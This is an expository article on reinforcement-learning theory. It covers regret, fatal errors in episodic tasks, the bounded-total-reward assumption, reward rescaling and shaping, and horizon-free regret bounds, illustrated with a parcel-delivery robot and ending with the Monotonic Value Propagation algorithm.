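# Bounded episode returns, horizon-free regret and the cost of fatal errors in reinforcement learning

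## Episodes, regret and fatal errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Much of the mathematical theory concerns how much reward the program misses while it is still learning what works. Theorists usually assume that the program works in separate runs, called episodes, that its environment resets after each one, and that rewards stay within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved a guarantee that does not weaken as episodes get longer, provided that the total reward in any episode is at most one. However, these assumptions also limit how bad a mistake can be, and some of the systems people would like to train, such as surgical robots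 and driverless cars, can make mistakes with no obvious limit.

### The delivery robot

A small example can illustrate most of the definitions. A robot delivers parcels in an office building. It starts each run in the mail room and has to reach one particular office. The short route crosses a landing at the top of a flight of stairs, while the long route follows a back corridor with no stairs to fall down. Poole and Mackworth (2017), in the textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty*, introduce decisions under risk with a similar robot, but theirs can also put on protective pads, and its outcomes range from severe damage to a quick arrival. Leaving out the pads and the degrees of damage reduces the problem to ten states and five actions.

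A *state* is a description of the situation, complete enough to determine the chances of whatever happens next. The robot has ten states: the mail room, the landing, the office, five stretches of back corridor, the foot of the stairs, and "parcel delivered". An *action* is a choice the robot can make at each step: drive north, south, east or west, or hand over the parcel. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Most of the robot's actions have a certain outcome. Driving east from the mail room always leads to the landing, and driving into a wall leaves the robot where it is. But the landing has a slippery floor, so driving east across it gets the robot to the office nine times in ten and sends it down the stairs one time in ten. Driving south from the landing always sends it down the stairs. A *reward* is the number the robot receives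 after each action. Handing over the parcel in the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the robot's work for that run. Everything else gives 0.

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a restriction on the states more than on the process, because a state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A fall that cracks a robot's wheel, for example, strictly speaking puts the robot in a different state, and a model whose ten states don't record wheel damage omits that difference.

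An *episode* is one run of at most H steps, where H is the *horizon*. For the robot, let H be 20. The *reset* after each episode puts the robot back in the mail room with a new parcel. In Sutton and Barto's scheme, the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. In one of their examples, a cart has to keep a hinged pole from falling over, and the pole is returned to vertical after every failure. A reset removes only the effects on the environment. The learner keeps its data, so it can learn from many episodes. The robot has one million episodes, which take a little under three years at a thousand a day.

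The *return* of an episode is the total reward in it, so the robot's return is 1 if it delivers the parcel and 0 if it doesn't. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is its average return. Always taking the long way has a value of 1, while always taking the short way has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The best policy therefore takes the long way, and its value, written V*, is 1. A policy may also depend on the number of steps left. If the robot is still in the mail room with only five steps left, it can't finish the long way, which takes seven, so its best choice is to risk the landing, which takes three.

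### Regret

These probabilities are unknown at the start, so the robot has to explore. Many standard algorithms explore optimistically. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, such an algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is large for actions that have seldom been tried, so an action that looks mediocre on thin evidence gets another try in case it is the best. In a building with stairs, the robot will therefore cross the landing several times before it gives up on the short way, and it will fall on some of those crossings.

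*Regret* measures what the learning has cost. Over K episodes it is

Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K),

where V₁ is the value of the policy that the learner played in episode 1, V₂ the value of the one it played in episode 2, and so on. (If episodes can begin in different states, both values in each bracket refer to the state in which that episode began.) The terms are averages and not what actually happened. Every episode in which the robot sets out to cross the landing adds 0.1 to the regret, whether it gets across or ends up at the bottom. Over many episodes the difference evens out: a thousand such episodes add 100 to the regret, and about 100 of them end in a fall.

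A robot that took the short way for all million episodes would have a regret of 100,000, and its average would stay at 0.1 per episode however long it continued. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret per episode goes to zero as the number of episodes grows, though its total regret can still keep growing. For example, if the total regret after K episodes is the square root of K, then after a million episodes the total is 1,000 and the average is 0.001. After a hundred million, the average has fallen to 0.0001, but the total has risen to 10,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this goal implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible, since a learner can achieve it despite any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough for the average to go to zero.

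A regret bound also gives a way to choose a single good policy. If we pick one of the million policies at random, its expected shortfall from V* is the expected regret divided by the number of episodes, which is 0.001 here. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall is then at most 0.01 with probability at least 90 percent. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, and Chen and colleagues derive the general version from the same inequality.

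An episodic problem with a horizon of one step is called a *contextual bandit*, and it is the standard of comparison for the whole theory. The learner sees a state (the context), picks one action and collects the reward. Its choice has no effect on the next context. A program that looks at each parcel in the mail room and chooses one of five trolleys for it faces a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, because a learner with only one context is like a gambler choosing among several machines, each with its own unknown rate of payment. Since contextual bandits are a special case of episodic problems, no guarantee that covers all episodic problems can beat the best possible guarantee for contextual bandits. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) ask how close it can come.

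A contextual bandit has no equivalent of the robot's stairs, because a poor choice affects only the reward for that choice and not later rewards. In the robot's building, a slip loses the reward that would have come later. The reward for the step itself doesn't show this loss, because driving east off the landing earns 0 whether or not the robot slips.

### Fatal errors

An *absorbing state* is one that leads only back to itself. A *fatal error* is an action that puts the learner into an absorbing state that gives no reward until the episode ends. Here are two of the robot's million runs, one safe and one fatal.

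| Step | Safe run: state and action | Reward | Fatal run: state and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail room, drive north | 0 | Mail room, drive east | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor, first stretch, drive north | 0 | Landing, drive east, slip and fall | 0 |
| 3 | Corridor, second stretch, drive east | 0 | Foot of the stairs, any action | 0 |
| 4 | Corridor, third stretch, drive east | 0 | Foot of the stairs, any action | 0 |
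| 5 | Corridor, fourth stretch, drive south | 0 | Foot of the stairs, any action | 0 |
| 6 | Corridor, fifth stretch, drive south | 0 | Foot of the stairs, any action | 0 |
| 7 | Office, hand over the parcel | 1 | Foot of the stairs, any action | 0 |
| 8–20 | Parcel delivered, any action | 0 | Foot of the stairs, any action | 0 |
| Return | | 1 | | 0 |

After the first move of the fatal run, the robot could still have turned back west from the landing and gone round by the corridor with steps to spare, so that move was not yet a fatal error. Ordinary mistakes are recoverable in the same way, and lose time or a little reward. After the slip, nothing the robot does in the remaining eighteen steps makes any difference.

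Both runs also end in an absorbing state with zero reward, "parcel delivered" in one and the foot of the stairs in the other, so they differ only in the reward the robot collected before it got there. This is the standard treatment, and Sutton and Barto use such a state to represent the end of any episode, good or bad. The return is therefore the same whether the robot lies at the foot of the stairs until step 20 or the episode stops when it lands there.

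Gymnasium, an open-source library of environments for testing learning programs, includes a widely used practice problem with the same structure. In *Frozen Lake*, a player crosses slippery ice towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The episode ends with a reward of 0 if the player moves into a hole or reaches the time limit, which is 100 steps on the small map. A player who falls into a hole therefore gets the same return as one who wanders on safe ice until the limit. Likewise, the robot gets the same return for bumping into the mail-room wall for twenty steps as it does for falling.

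### Three meanings of "catastrophe"

Researchers often call dangerous mistakes in learning catastrophes, usually meaning that the harm is irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. The word "catastrophe" is too broad for questions about episodes and bounded rewards, because it can mean a lost episode, an outsized loss or lasting damage, and a theorem may deal with only one of these.

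The table shows a lost episode. The parcel does not arrive, the return is 0, and the robot starts the next episode from the mail room, unaffected by the failure.

An outsized loss is larger than anything an episode ordinarily earns. Suppose the falling robot hits somebody on the stairs. The next run can still earn 1, because the robot and the building are undamaged, but anyone would count the injury as worse than a hundred undelivered parcels. Sutton and Barto give a milder example, in which a robot earns 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It then resumes work with a full battery, so the loss is limited to three cans' worth. At the other extreme, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a contextual bandit in which the learner can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, for a reward that is at most 1 but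 has no lower limit, so a single step can ruin the learner.

Lasting damage is harm that a reset does not undo. For example, the fall might bend an axle and slow every later run, or the management might ban the robot from the upper floors. No single episode has to look terrible. Plaut and colleagues study learners that never get a reset, in environments where some states may be permanently unreachable from others. In their example, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, and the learner cannot tell which is which before trying one. The reward on any given day in Hell may be only slightly lower than in Heaven, but the learner can never leave.

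One accident can cause an outsized loss, lasting damage and a lost episode, but the theory separates them because different assumptions exclude them. According to Liaw and Plaut, nearly all work on learning by trial and error assumes that every error is recoverable. For bandits, bounding the rewards, or at least their averages, is enough. Where actions also change the state, theorists add either a reset after each episode or the assumption that the learner can get from any state to any other. Tight enough bounds on reward exclude the outsized loss and the reset excludes lasting damage, but an episode can still be lost under both.

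When the robot falls, the parcel goes undelivered and the next run begins in the mail room. The manager of a real building would also worry about repairs or a visitor in hospital, but the example does not yet assign a number to these harms. We could try to include them by setting the reward for landing at the foot of the stairs to −10, or −10,000. Whether the theory would still apply depends on what it assumes about the rewards in an episode, and those assumptions also determine the most reward a fall can lose in this model.

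## The assumption that an episode earns at most one

Suppose the building's managers consider a fall down the stairs ten times as bad as a delivery is good, and set the reward for landing at the foot of the stairs to −10. Zhang and colleagues' regret bound then no longer applies, because it requires nonnegative rewards that add up to at most 1 in every episode. The managers can rewrite the penalty so that the bound applies again, but the obvious ways to do this either weaken the guarantee or enlarge the model.

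### Two limits on reward

There are two common ways to keep an episode's return between 0 and 1. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, call them reward uniformity and bounded total reward. Write r_h for the reward at step h. *Reward uniformity* limits each step separately:

0 ≤ r_h ≤ 1/H for every step h.

*Bounded total reward* limits the sum:

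r_h ≥ 0 for every step h, and r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ≤ 1.

The limit on the sum has to hold in every episode that could occur, whatever policy the learner follows, not just on average. A machine that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, has an average reward of 1 but breaks the assumption.

In an episode of 100 steps, reward uniformity allows a reward of at most 0.01 per step, so an episode can earn 1 only if every step gives the maximum. A robot rewarded only for handing over a parcel could earn no more than 0.01. Bounded total reward allows a reward of 1 for the handover, as long as nothing else is rewarded. Any environment that satisfies reward uniformity also satisfies bounded total reward, since 100 × 0.01 = 1, but the robot with a handover reward of 1 satisfies only bounded total reward.

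We could try to fit the robot into the uniform scheme by giving it a reward of 0.01 at the handover and at every step after it. That changes the task, because the robot now earns more for delivering sooner. With 100 steps, a delivery by the back corridor would earn 0.94 and a successful crossing of the landing 0.98, instead of 1 each.

Bounded total reward is the more natural assumption when rewards are sparse, meaning that most steps give no reward and a few give a large one. It also makes the theory harder. Zhang and colleagues explain that an algorithm's designer must consider the structure of the whole episode, because there is no useful limit on the reward from individual steps.

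### Converting between scales

Most older papers let the reward at each step range from 0 to 1, so an episode's total can reach H. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) points out that dividing every reward by H turns this convention into reward uniformity. The division changes how the theorems look without changing the environment.

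*Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) uses the older scale. It proves that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs at least SAH²/ε² episodes to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. With ten states, five actions and ε = 1, the formula gives 500,000 episodes for a horizon of 100 and 50 million for a horizon of 1,000, so learning appears to become a hundred times harder when episodes are ten times longer.

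But the maximum return has also gone up, from 100 to 1,000. An error of 1 was 1% of the maximum in the shorter problem and is 0.1% in the longer one, so we are requiring ten times the relative accuracy. If we ask for 1% in both cases, ε becomes 10 in the longer problem and the answer is 500,000 again. With returns between 0 and 1, the formula is SA/ε², which doesn't depend on the horizon.

Going from reward uniformity to bounded total reward loosens the bound more. Suppose an algorithm has a regret bound of √(SAK) under reward uniformity, again leaving out constants, logarithms and any part that does not grow with K. For the robot's ten states, five actions and million episodes, this comes to about 7,100. The robot violates reward uniformity, because it earns 1 for its handover and the limit for a 20-step episode is 1/20. We can divide its rewards by 20 and run the algorithm on those, but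 in the original units the bound is then 20 times as large, about 141,000. Taking the short way in every episode gives a regret of only 100,000, so the converted bound doesn't rule out that the algorithm always does this.

In general, this conversion multiplies a regret bound by H and the number of episodes in a PAC guarantee by H². The second factor is H² because an error of ε in the original units is ε/H in the rescaled units, and the formula for the number of episodes divides by the square of the error.

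Zhang and colleagues call the conversion suboptimal, and a direct analysis can do much better. Zanette and Brunskill kept the older limit of 1 per step, but wrote their bound in terms of G, the largest return that any episode can produce. The part of the bound that grows with K is G√(SAK), which depends on the number of steps H only through G. If an episode can earn 1 at every step, then G = H and the factor of H returns. If it can earn at most 1 in total, then G = 1 and the factor disappears. The algorithm doesn't need to know G in advance.

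### The open problem

Theorists had occasionally normalized values since the early 2000s, reasoning that an error of ε means little without knowing the largest possible value. *Open Problem* (Jiang and Agarwal, 2018) made bounded total reward a research topic in its own right. Reinforcement learning researchers regard long horizons as very challenging, yet the best PAC bounds depended on the horizon only superficially. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether one could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon without those assumptions.

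The questionable assumption was that rewards are uniformly small, with no step in an episode of H steps earning more than 1/H. This excludes tasks where everything depends on one success near the end. Capping the total reward at 1 while allowing large rewards at single steps gives a fair comparison between short and long problems, since the stakes are the same in both.

The question also depends on counting episodes rather than steps. Li and colleagues note that the number of steps a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy grows at least in proportion to the horizon H, even with a simulator that can start from any state. In their setting, a partial episode counts as a full one.

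Many earlier bounds were also uninformative until the number of episodes far exceeded the number of steps in each. This is a serious limitation in control problems. A controller that issues a hundred commands a second for an hour has a horizon of 360,000 steps, and that many one-hour episodes would take 41 years.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that under bounded total reward a learner needs on the order of SAH/ε² episodes. A contextual bandit needs about SA/ε², so a 100-step problem would take a hundred times as many episodes as a one-step problem with the same maximum total reward. Other researchers disproved the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only with logarithms of H.

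### Penalties as forgone reward

This work was about the difficulty of long tasks, and the limits of 0 and 1 were a choice of units. The robot example shows how these limits affect a penalty. The robot's return is now 1 for a delivery, −10 for a fall, and 0 if it idles in the mail room.

The penalty changes one of the robot's decisions. Without it, a robot still in the mail room with five steps left should risk the landing. With the penalty of 10, the landing has an expected return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 and staying put returns 0, so the robot should stay. Staying is better for any penalty above 9.

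Adding 10 to the return of every episode and dividing by 11 makes a delivery worth 1, an idle run 10/11 and a fall 0. Every policy's average return changes in the same way, so the policies keep their order. With five steps left, staying is worth 0.909 and crossing 0.9. The change is a positive linear transformation (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant), which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) lists among the changes that preserve the best policy. By this reasoning, limiting returns to between 0 and 1 seems harmless.

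After the change, however, a fall earns the robot 0 instead of a negative reward. It is bad only because the robot misses the 10/11 it would have received for doing no harm. Failure can appear only as missed reward, of at most 1 per episode. If the managers had set the penalty to −10,000, a fall would still be worth 0 and a delivery 1, but an idle run would be worth 0.9999. A learner would then have to detect a difference of 0.0001 to find out that deliveries are worth making. One unit of regret would also represent 10,001 of the managers' original units instead of 11.

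### Rewriting the penalty step by step

The change so far applied to whole episodes, but a Markov decision process gives a reward at each step. The simplest way to remove the −10 is to add 10 to the reward of every step. Over 20 steps this adds 200 to every return, so the managers have to divide by 201 to bring returns back to at most 1.

| Outcome | Return with penalty | Whole return shifted and rescaled | Every step shifted, then rescaled |
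|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle in the mail room | 0 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| Fall | −10 | 0 | 0.945 |

The three outcomes are still in the right order, but they all now lie between 0.945 and 1. A general regret bound allows for returns anywhere between 0 and 1. To convert it back to the original units, we multiply it by 201, compared with 11 for the whole-episode version. The guarantee is therefore about 18 times weaker, and this factor grows in proportion to the horizon.

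Shifting the reward at every step also works only if all episodes have the same length. Suppose the episode stops as soon as the robot delivers or falls. Each extra step now adds 10, so a delivery at step 7 earns 71 and an idle run earns 200. The best policy is to bump into the mail-room wall for thirteen steps and then take the back corridor, delivering at step 20 for 201. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which the learner receives a negative reward for each step until it reaches a goal. If a shift makes that reward positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes a remedy, which is to continue each finished episode in an absorbing state that gives zero reward. The managers have to add these extra steps before the shift, so that the steps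 receive the 10 as well.

A better idea is to move the penalty to the end of the episode and cancel it there. Ng and colleagues showed how to move rewards around without changing the best policy. Their method gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and adds to the reward of each move the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. Over an episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so the additions sum to the last potential minus the first. If the foot of the stairs has a potential of 10 and every other state 0, the reward for the slip becomes −10 + 10 = 0.

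If a finite episode ends while the fallen robot still has its potential of 10, the penalty vanishes, and with five steps left the robot will again risk the landing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this problem and a known solution, setting the potential to zero when the episode ends. The fallen robot then receives its −10 at step 20. Adding 10 to the reward at the last step of every episode cancels this penalty. Dividing all rewards by 11 then gives a scheme that satisfies bounded total reward, with 1/11 for a delivery and a single reward of 10/11 at the end for not having fallen.

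This reproduces the whole-episode version exactly, but the reward depends on the step number, which the robot's ten states don't include. Adding a step counter turns the ten states into 200, so a bound of √(SAK) grows by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Zhang and colleagues give the same factor, √H, as unavoidable in general when transition probabilities and rewards can vary from step to step. An algorithm built for this case could probably avoid much of this increase, since only the final reward depends on the time and the floor is equally slippery at every step, but it would need its own proof.

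The state also has to record harm that doesn't stop the robot. If the robot knocks somebody over and then delivers its parcel, the final reward has to depend on whether the accident happened, so each state needs a version with the accident and one without.

The managers could try to avoid the counter by giving the robot a reward of 1/22 for each step that does not end at the foot of the stairs, or 10/11 over 20 steps, but a late fall would then forfeit less reward than an early one. With five steps left, staying in the mail room would earn another 5/22, or 0.23, while trying the landing would earn 0.29 on average, so the robot would take the risk that the penalty was meant to prevent.

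### Where zero lies

All these schemes depend on the reward the learner receives after a fatal error, which is usually set to zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied the consequences of that choice for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI cannot be built because it requires calculations that no computer can carry out.

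The probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next observations and rewards may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They proved that an agent maximizing expected reward behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of zero, even though the model doesn't specify that reward.

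The consequences depend on the sign of the other rewards. If they are non-negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If they are all negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. This shift affects behavior, which subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't, because death keeps its implicit reward of zero.

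The same reversal can occur with the delivery robot. Suppose we subtract 1 from each of the original rewards, without the penalty, so that handing over the parcel earns 0 and every other step earns −1. If the episode stops at a delivery or a fall, the back corridor earns −6. Driving to the landing and straight down the stairs earns −2, the same as a successful delivery across the landing. The robot should therefore head for the landing, where its return is the same whether or not the parcel arrives. If every episode instead runs for the full 20 steps, and every step except the handover earns −1, including those spent at the foot of the stairs, then a delivery earns −19 and everything else −20, and the back corridor is best again.

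Martin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward range might serve as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

They also found that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident of its safety the more risks it survives. Suppose a learner starts with equal odds on two hypotheses, that a crossing is harmless and that it kills one time in ten. After surviving ten crossings, it will put the chance of the dangerous hypothesis at about 26 percent. It can never learn from the event that would correct it, because that event would kill it. The delivery robot doesn't have this problem, because the reset lets it learn from its falls.

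Where zero falls among the rewards also affects trained systems. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested programs that infer rewards from demonstrations. When the rewards were always positive, the programs failed at every task and ran each episode to the time limit. Always-negative rewards made them finish quickly, which helped when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task where episodes could end in other ways, episodes were shorter but the programs succeeded less often. Researchers who train simulated bodies to balance or move often add an "alive bonus", a fixed reward for each step before the episode ends. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows why they need it, using a simulated pendulum that incurs costs at every step. If an episode stops when the pendulum leaves the desired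 region, ending the episode early can become a good strategy.

Bounded total reward rules out this reversal. Since no reward is negative and a fallen robot earns nothing more, falling can never be better than carrying on. But it can be just as good if only deliveries earn reward and the robot has no time left to make one. Martin and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorems, arguing that the agent then has no interesting decision to make.

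## Regret bounds that do not grow with episode length

Theorists have proved that a longer horizon adds almost no regret when every return is between 0 and 1 and the environment has finitely many states and the same transition probabilities at every step. The proofs rely on the cap of 1 in several places.

### The best any learner can do

No learner can guarantee a regret much below √(SAK), even if every episode lasts a single step, as in a contextual bandit. If the S contexts are equally common and the learner has no reason to favor any of the A actions, it tries each action about K/(SA) times in each context. That is 20,000 tries for the robot's ten states, five actions and million episodes. An average over 20,000 tries is typically off by about 1/√20,000, or 0.007. If the best action in each context beats the others by only 0.007, the learner can't reliably identify it and loses 0.007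 in a large share of the episodes. A million such losses total about 7,100, which is √(SAK). The learner would detect a wider gap sooner and would lose less per episode with a narrower one.

The same lower bound applies to episodic problems, because they include contextual bandits. It rises if the environment can change during an episode. If the landing could be wet at step 2, dry at step 3 and icy at step 4, the robot would have to learn 20 sets of transition probabilities instead of one, and the lower bound would be √(SAHK), or about 31,600. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) explain in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the extra √H is necessary because the number of unknown quantities grows in proportion to H. The results below therefore concern *time-homogeneous* environments, whose transition probabilities are the same at every step.

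### Six upper bounds

Under bounded total reward, the full 2019 regret bound of Zanette and Brunskill is √(SAK) + S²AH² + S^1.5·A·H^2.5. The last two terms don't grow with the number of episodes K, but they still depend on the horizon H. Theorists call √(SAK) the *leading term* and the sum of the other two the *burn-in term*, because that sum dominates until K is large. For a robot with ten states, five actions and a horizon of 1,000, the burn-in term is about 5.5 billion. An episode can't lose more than 1, so regret over K episodes is at most K anyway, and the bound is uninformative until the robot has run for billions of episodes.

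A year later, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) reduced the dependence on H to logarithms in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* They listed the best policy for every environment whose probabilities and rewards are multiples of some tiny number. Any real environment is close to one of these, so the list contains a near-optimal policy for it. The list is enormous, but the learner doesn't have to run every policy on it. Whenever the robot drives east from the landing, it records where it ended up, and it can use the record later to simulate any other policy that drives east from there. It runs a policy for real only if the simulation is too likely to run out of records. The number of episodes then grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and so with logarithms of H. But the computer still has to work through the whole list, which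 takes exponential time.

Monotonic Value Propagation, a 2021 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, made this practical to compute and reduced the regret to √(SAK) + S²A, times logarithms that include log H. The log H factor hardly matters for most purposes, since lengthening an episode from 20 steps to 20 million raises log₂H only from about 4 to about 24. It does matter if H is exponentially large. In an example from the 2022 paper, H = 2^K, so log₂H equals K and the bound is no better than the trivial one.

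Li and colleagues were the first to remove H completely. Their learner collects data by trying every *stationary* policy, meaning one that picks the same action in a given state however many steps remain. The robot has 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) such policies. In general, the number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2022 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues avoids this exponential growth by adapting its exploration to the data it has already collected. It runs in polynomial time, but its bound contains high powers of S and A. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues restored the leading term to √(SAK) and confined the high powers to the burn-in term.

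The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except logarithms of H. Two of the works bound the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best, and the other four bound regret.

| Work | Year | Guarantee | Dependence on H | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zanette and Brunskill | 2019 | Regret √(SAK) + S²AH² + S^1.5·A·H^2.5 | Polynomial, in the burn-in term | Yes |
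| Wang and colleagues | 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes | Logarithmic (log³H) | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2021 | Regret √(SAK) + S²A | Logarithmic | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | Regret √(S⁹A³K) | None | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | Regret √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | None | Yes |
| Lower bound | | Regret √(SAK) | None | |

For the robot, the 2021 bound is more useful than the newest one, from 2026. With ten states and five actions, the 2026 bound's burn-in term, S⁸A³, is 12.5 billion, so the bound beats the trivial limit of 1 per episode only after 12.5 billion episodes. Its leading term overtakes the burn-in term after about 3 × 10¹⁸ episodes. The burn-in term of the 2021 bound is only 500 before constants and logarithms. The 2026 result settles the theoretical question of whether an arbitrarily long horizon must worsen the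 leading term at all.

All six results also require few enough states to visit each one. In *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) handled environments with too many states for that, even infinitely many. They assumed that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of each state and action, and kept the cap on total reward. Their regret bound is d^5.5·√K + d^6.5, times logarithms that include log H, and does not depend on S. With ten features, the bound beats the trivial limit only after about 10¹¹ episodes, and the algorithm is too computationally inefficient to run on large problems. The linear mixture model is an easier case because the environment is an unknown blend of d known ones, so the learner has only d numbers to find. Other researchers already had an efficient, nearly horizon-free algorithm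 for it.

### How Monotonic Value Propagation works

The 2021 algorithm uses the optimistic approach of adding an uncertainty bonus to estimated reward. For every state s, action a and step h, it keeps an estimate Q_h(s,a) of the reward it can collect from step h onward if it takes a in s and then acts as well as possible. All estimates start at 1, the most an episode can earn. This includes the estimates for actions at the foot of the stairs, because the algorithm has no data yet showing that nothing happens there. In state s at step h, the algorithm takes the action with the highest estimate, and V_h(s) denotes that estimate.

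After every move, the algorithm adds to its counts. If the robot has driven east from the landing 512 times and fallen on 49 of those tries, the algorithm estimates the chance of falling as 49/512, or 9.6 percent.

The algorithm recomputes the probabilities for an action in a given state only when the number of times it has tried that action there reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it recalculates all the values at the end of that episode. Over a million episodes of 20 steps, a count can reach at most 25 of these thresholds. The robot has 50 combinations of state and action, so at most 1,250 episodes trigger an update. If each episode had a million steps instead of 20, the limit would rise only to 2,000.

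The recalculation runs backward from the last step to the first:

Q_h(s,a) = min{ r̂ + P̂V_{h+1} + b, 1 }.

Here r̂ is the estimated reward for taking a in s, and P̂V_{h+1} is the average of V_{h+1} over the possible next states, weighted by their estimated probabilities. The bonus b is

b = c₁√(Var · ι/n) + c₂√(r̂ · ι/n) + c₃ · ι/n,

where n is the number of tries at the last update and Var is the variance of V_{h+1} over the possible next states. The quantity ι is ln(2/δ), where δ is a small probability of failure that we choose in advance. The constants are c₁ = 460/9, c₂ = 2√2 and c₃ = 544/9.

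Because the bonus depends on the variance, the agent explores more where the outcomes of an action vary most in value. If the office is worth 1 and the foot of the stairs 0, driving east from the landing has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Driving north from the mail room always leads to the same stretch of corridor, so its variance is 0 and its bonus shrinks like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n.

Taking the smaller of the sum and 1 is the first use of the cap. It loses nothing, because no true value can exceed 1, and it has a large effect early on. With δ = 0.01, ι is about 5.3, and the last term of the bonus alone is above 1 until n reaches 512, so an action that the robot has tried 300 times still has an estimate of exactly 1.

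### Optimism and monotonicity

The method works only if the estimates are *optimistic*, meaning that with high probability Q_h(s,a) is never below the true optimal value Q*_h(s,a). We can prove this by working backward from the last step. Suppose V_{h+1} is at least as high as the optimal value V*_{h+1} in every state. If the algorithm put V*_{h+1} into its formula, the bonus would cover the likely error in the estimated probabilities, and the result would be at least Q*_h. But the algorithm doesn't know V*_{h+1}, so it uses V_{h+1} instead. We therefore need *monotonicity*, meaning that higher inputs to the formula never produce a lower output.

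This property doesn't hold automatically. Raising the value of the worse outcome raises the average, but it also brings the outcomes closer together, which lowers the variance and therefore the bonus. Suppose the office has an estimated value of 0.5, the foot of the stairs has an estimated value of 0, and the bonus is just (20/3)√(Var · ι/n). After 100ι tries, driving east from the landing has an average value of 0.45 and a bonus of 0.1, for a total of 0.55. If we raise the value of the foot of the stairs to 0.5, the average rises to 0.5, but the variance and the bonus fall to 0, so the total drops to 0.5.

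The remedy is to set the bonus to the larger of (20/3)√(Var · ι/n) and (400/9)ι/n, which keeps it from shrinking too far. In the example, the second quantity is 0.444, so the total now rises from 0.894 to 0.944.

To see that this always works, raise the value of one next state, whose probability is p, by a small amount x. The average rises by px. The square-root part of the bonus may fall, but while it is the larger of the two, some calculus shows that it falls by at most

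px × (20/3)² ÷ (400/9) × (distance of that state's value from the average).

The constants cancel exactly, since (20/3)² = 400/9. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the distance is at most 1 and the fall can't exceed the rise. This is the second use of the cap. If values could reach 10, the distance could too, and the minimum bonus would have to be ten times as large. The algorithm's own bonus adds its terms instead of taking the larger one, so it is always large enough for the argument.

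Earlier algorithms with the same leading term lacked this property. Their bonuses included correction terms for the difference between V_{h+1} and V*_{h+1}. Zhang and colleagues explain that the total correction is acceptably small only if the value estimates are accurate to within about ε/H, which takes a number of episodes at least proportional to H.

### Why the bonuses add up to so little

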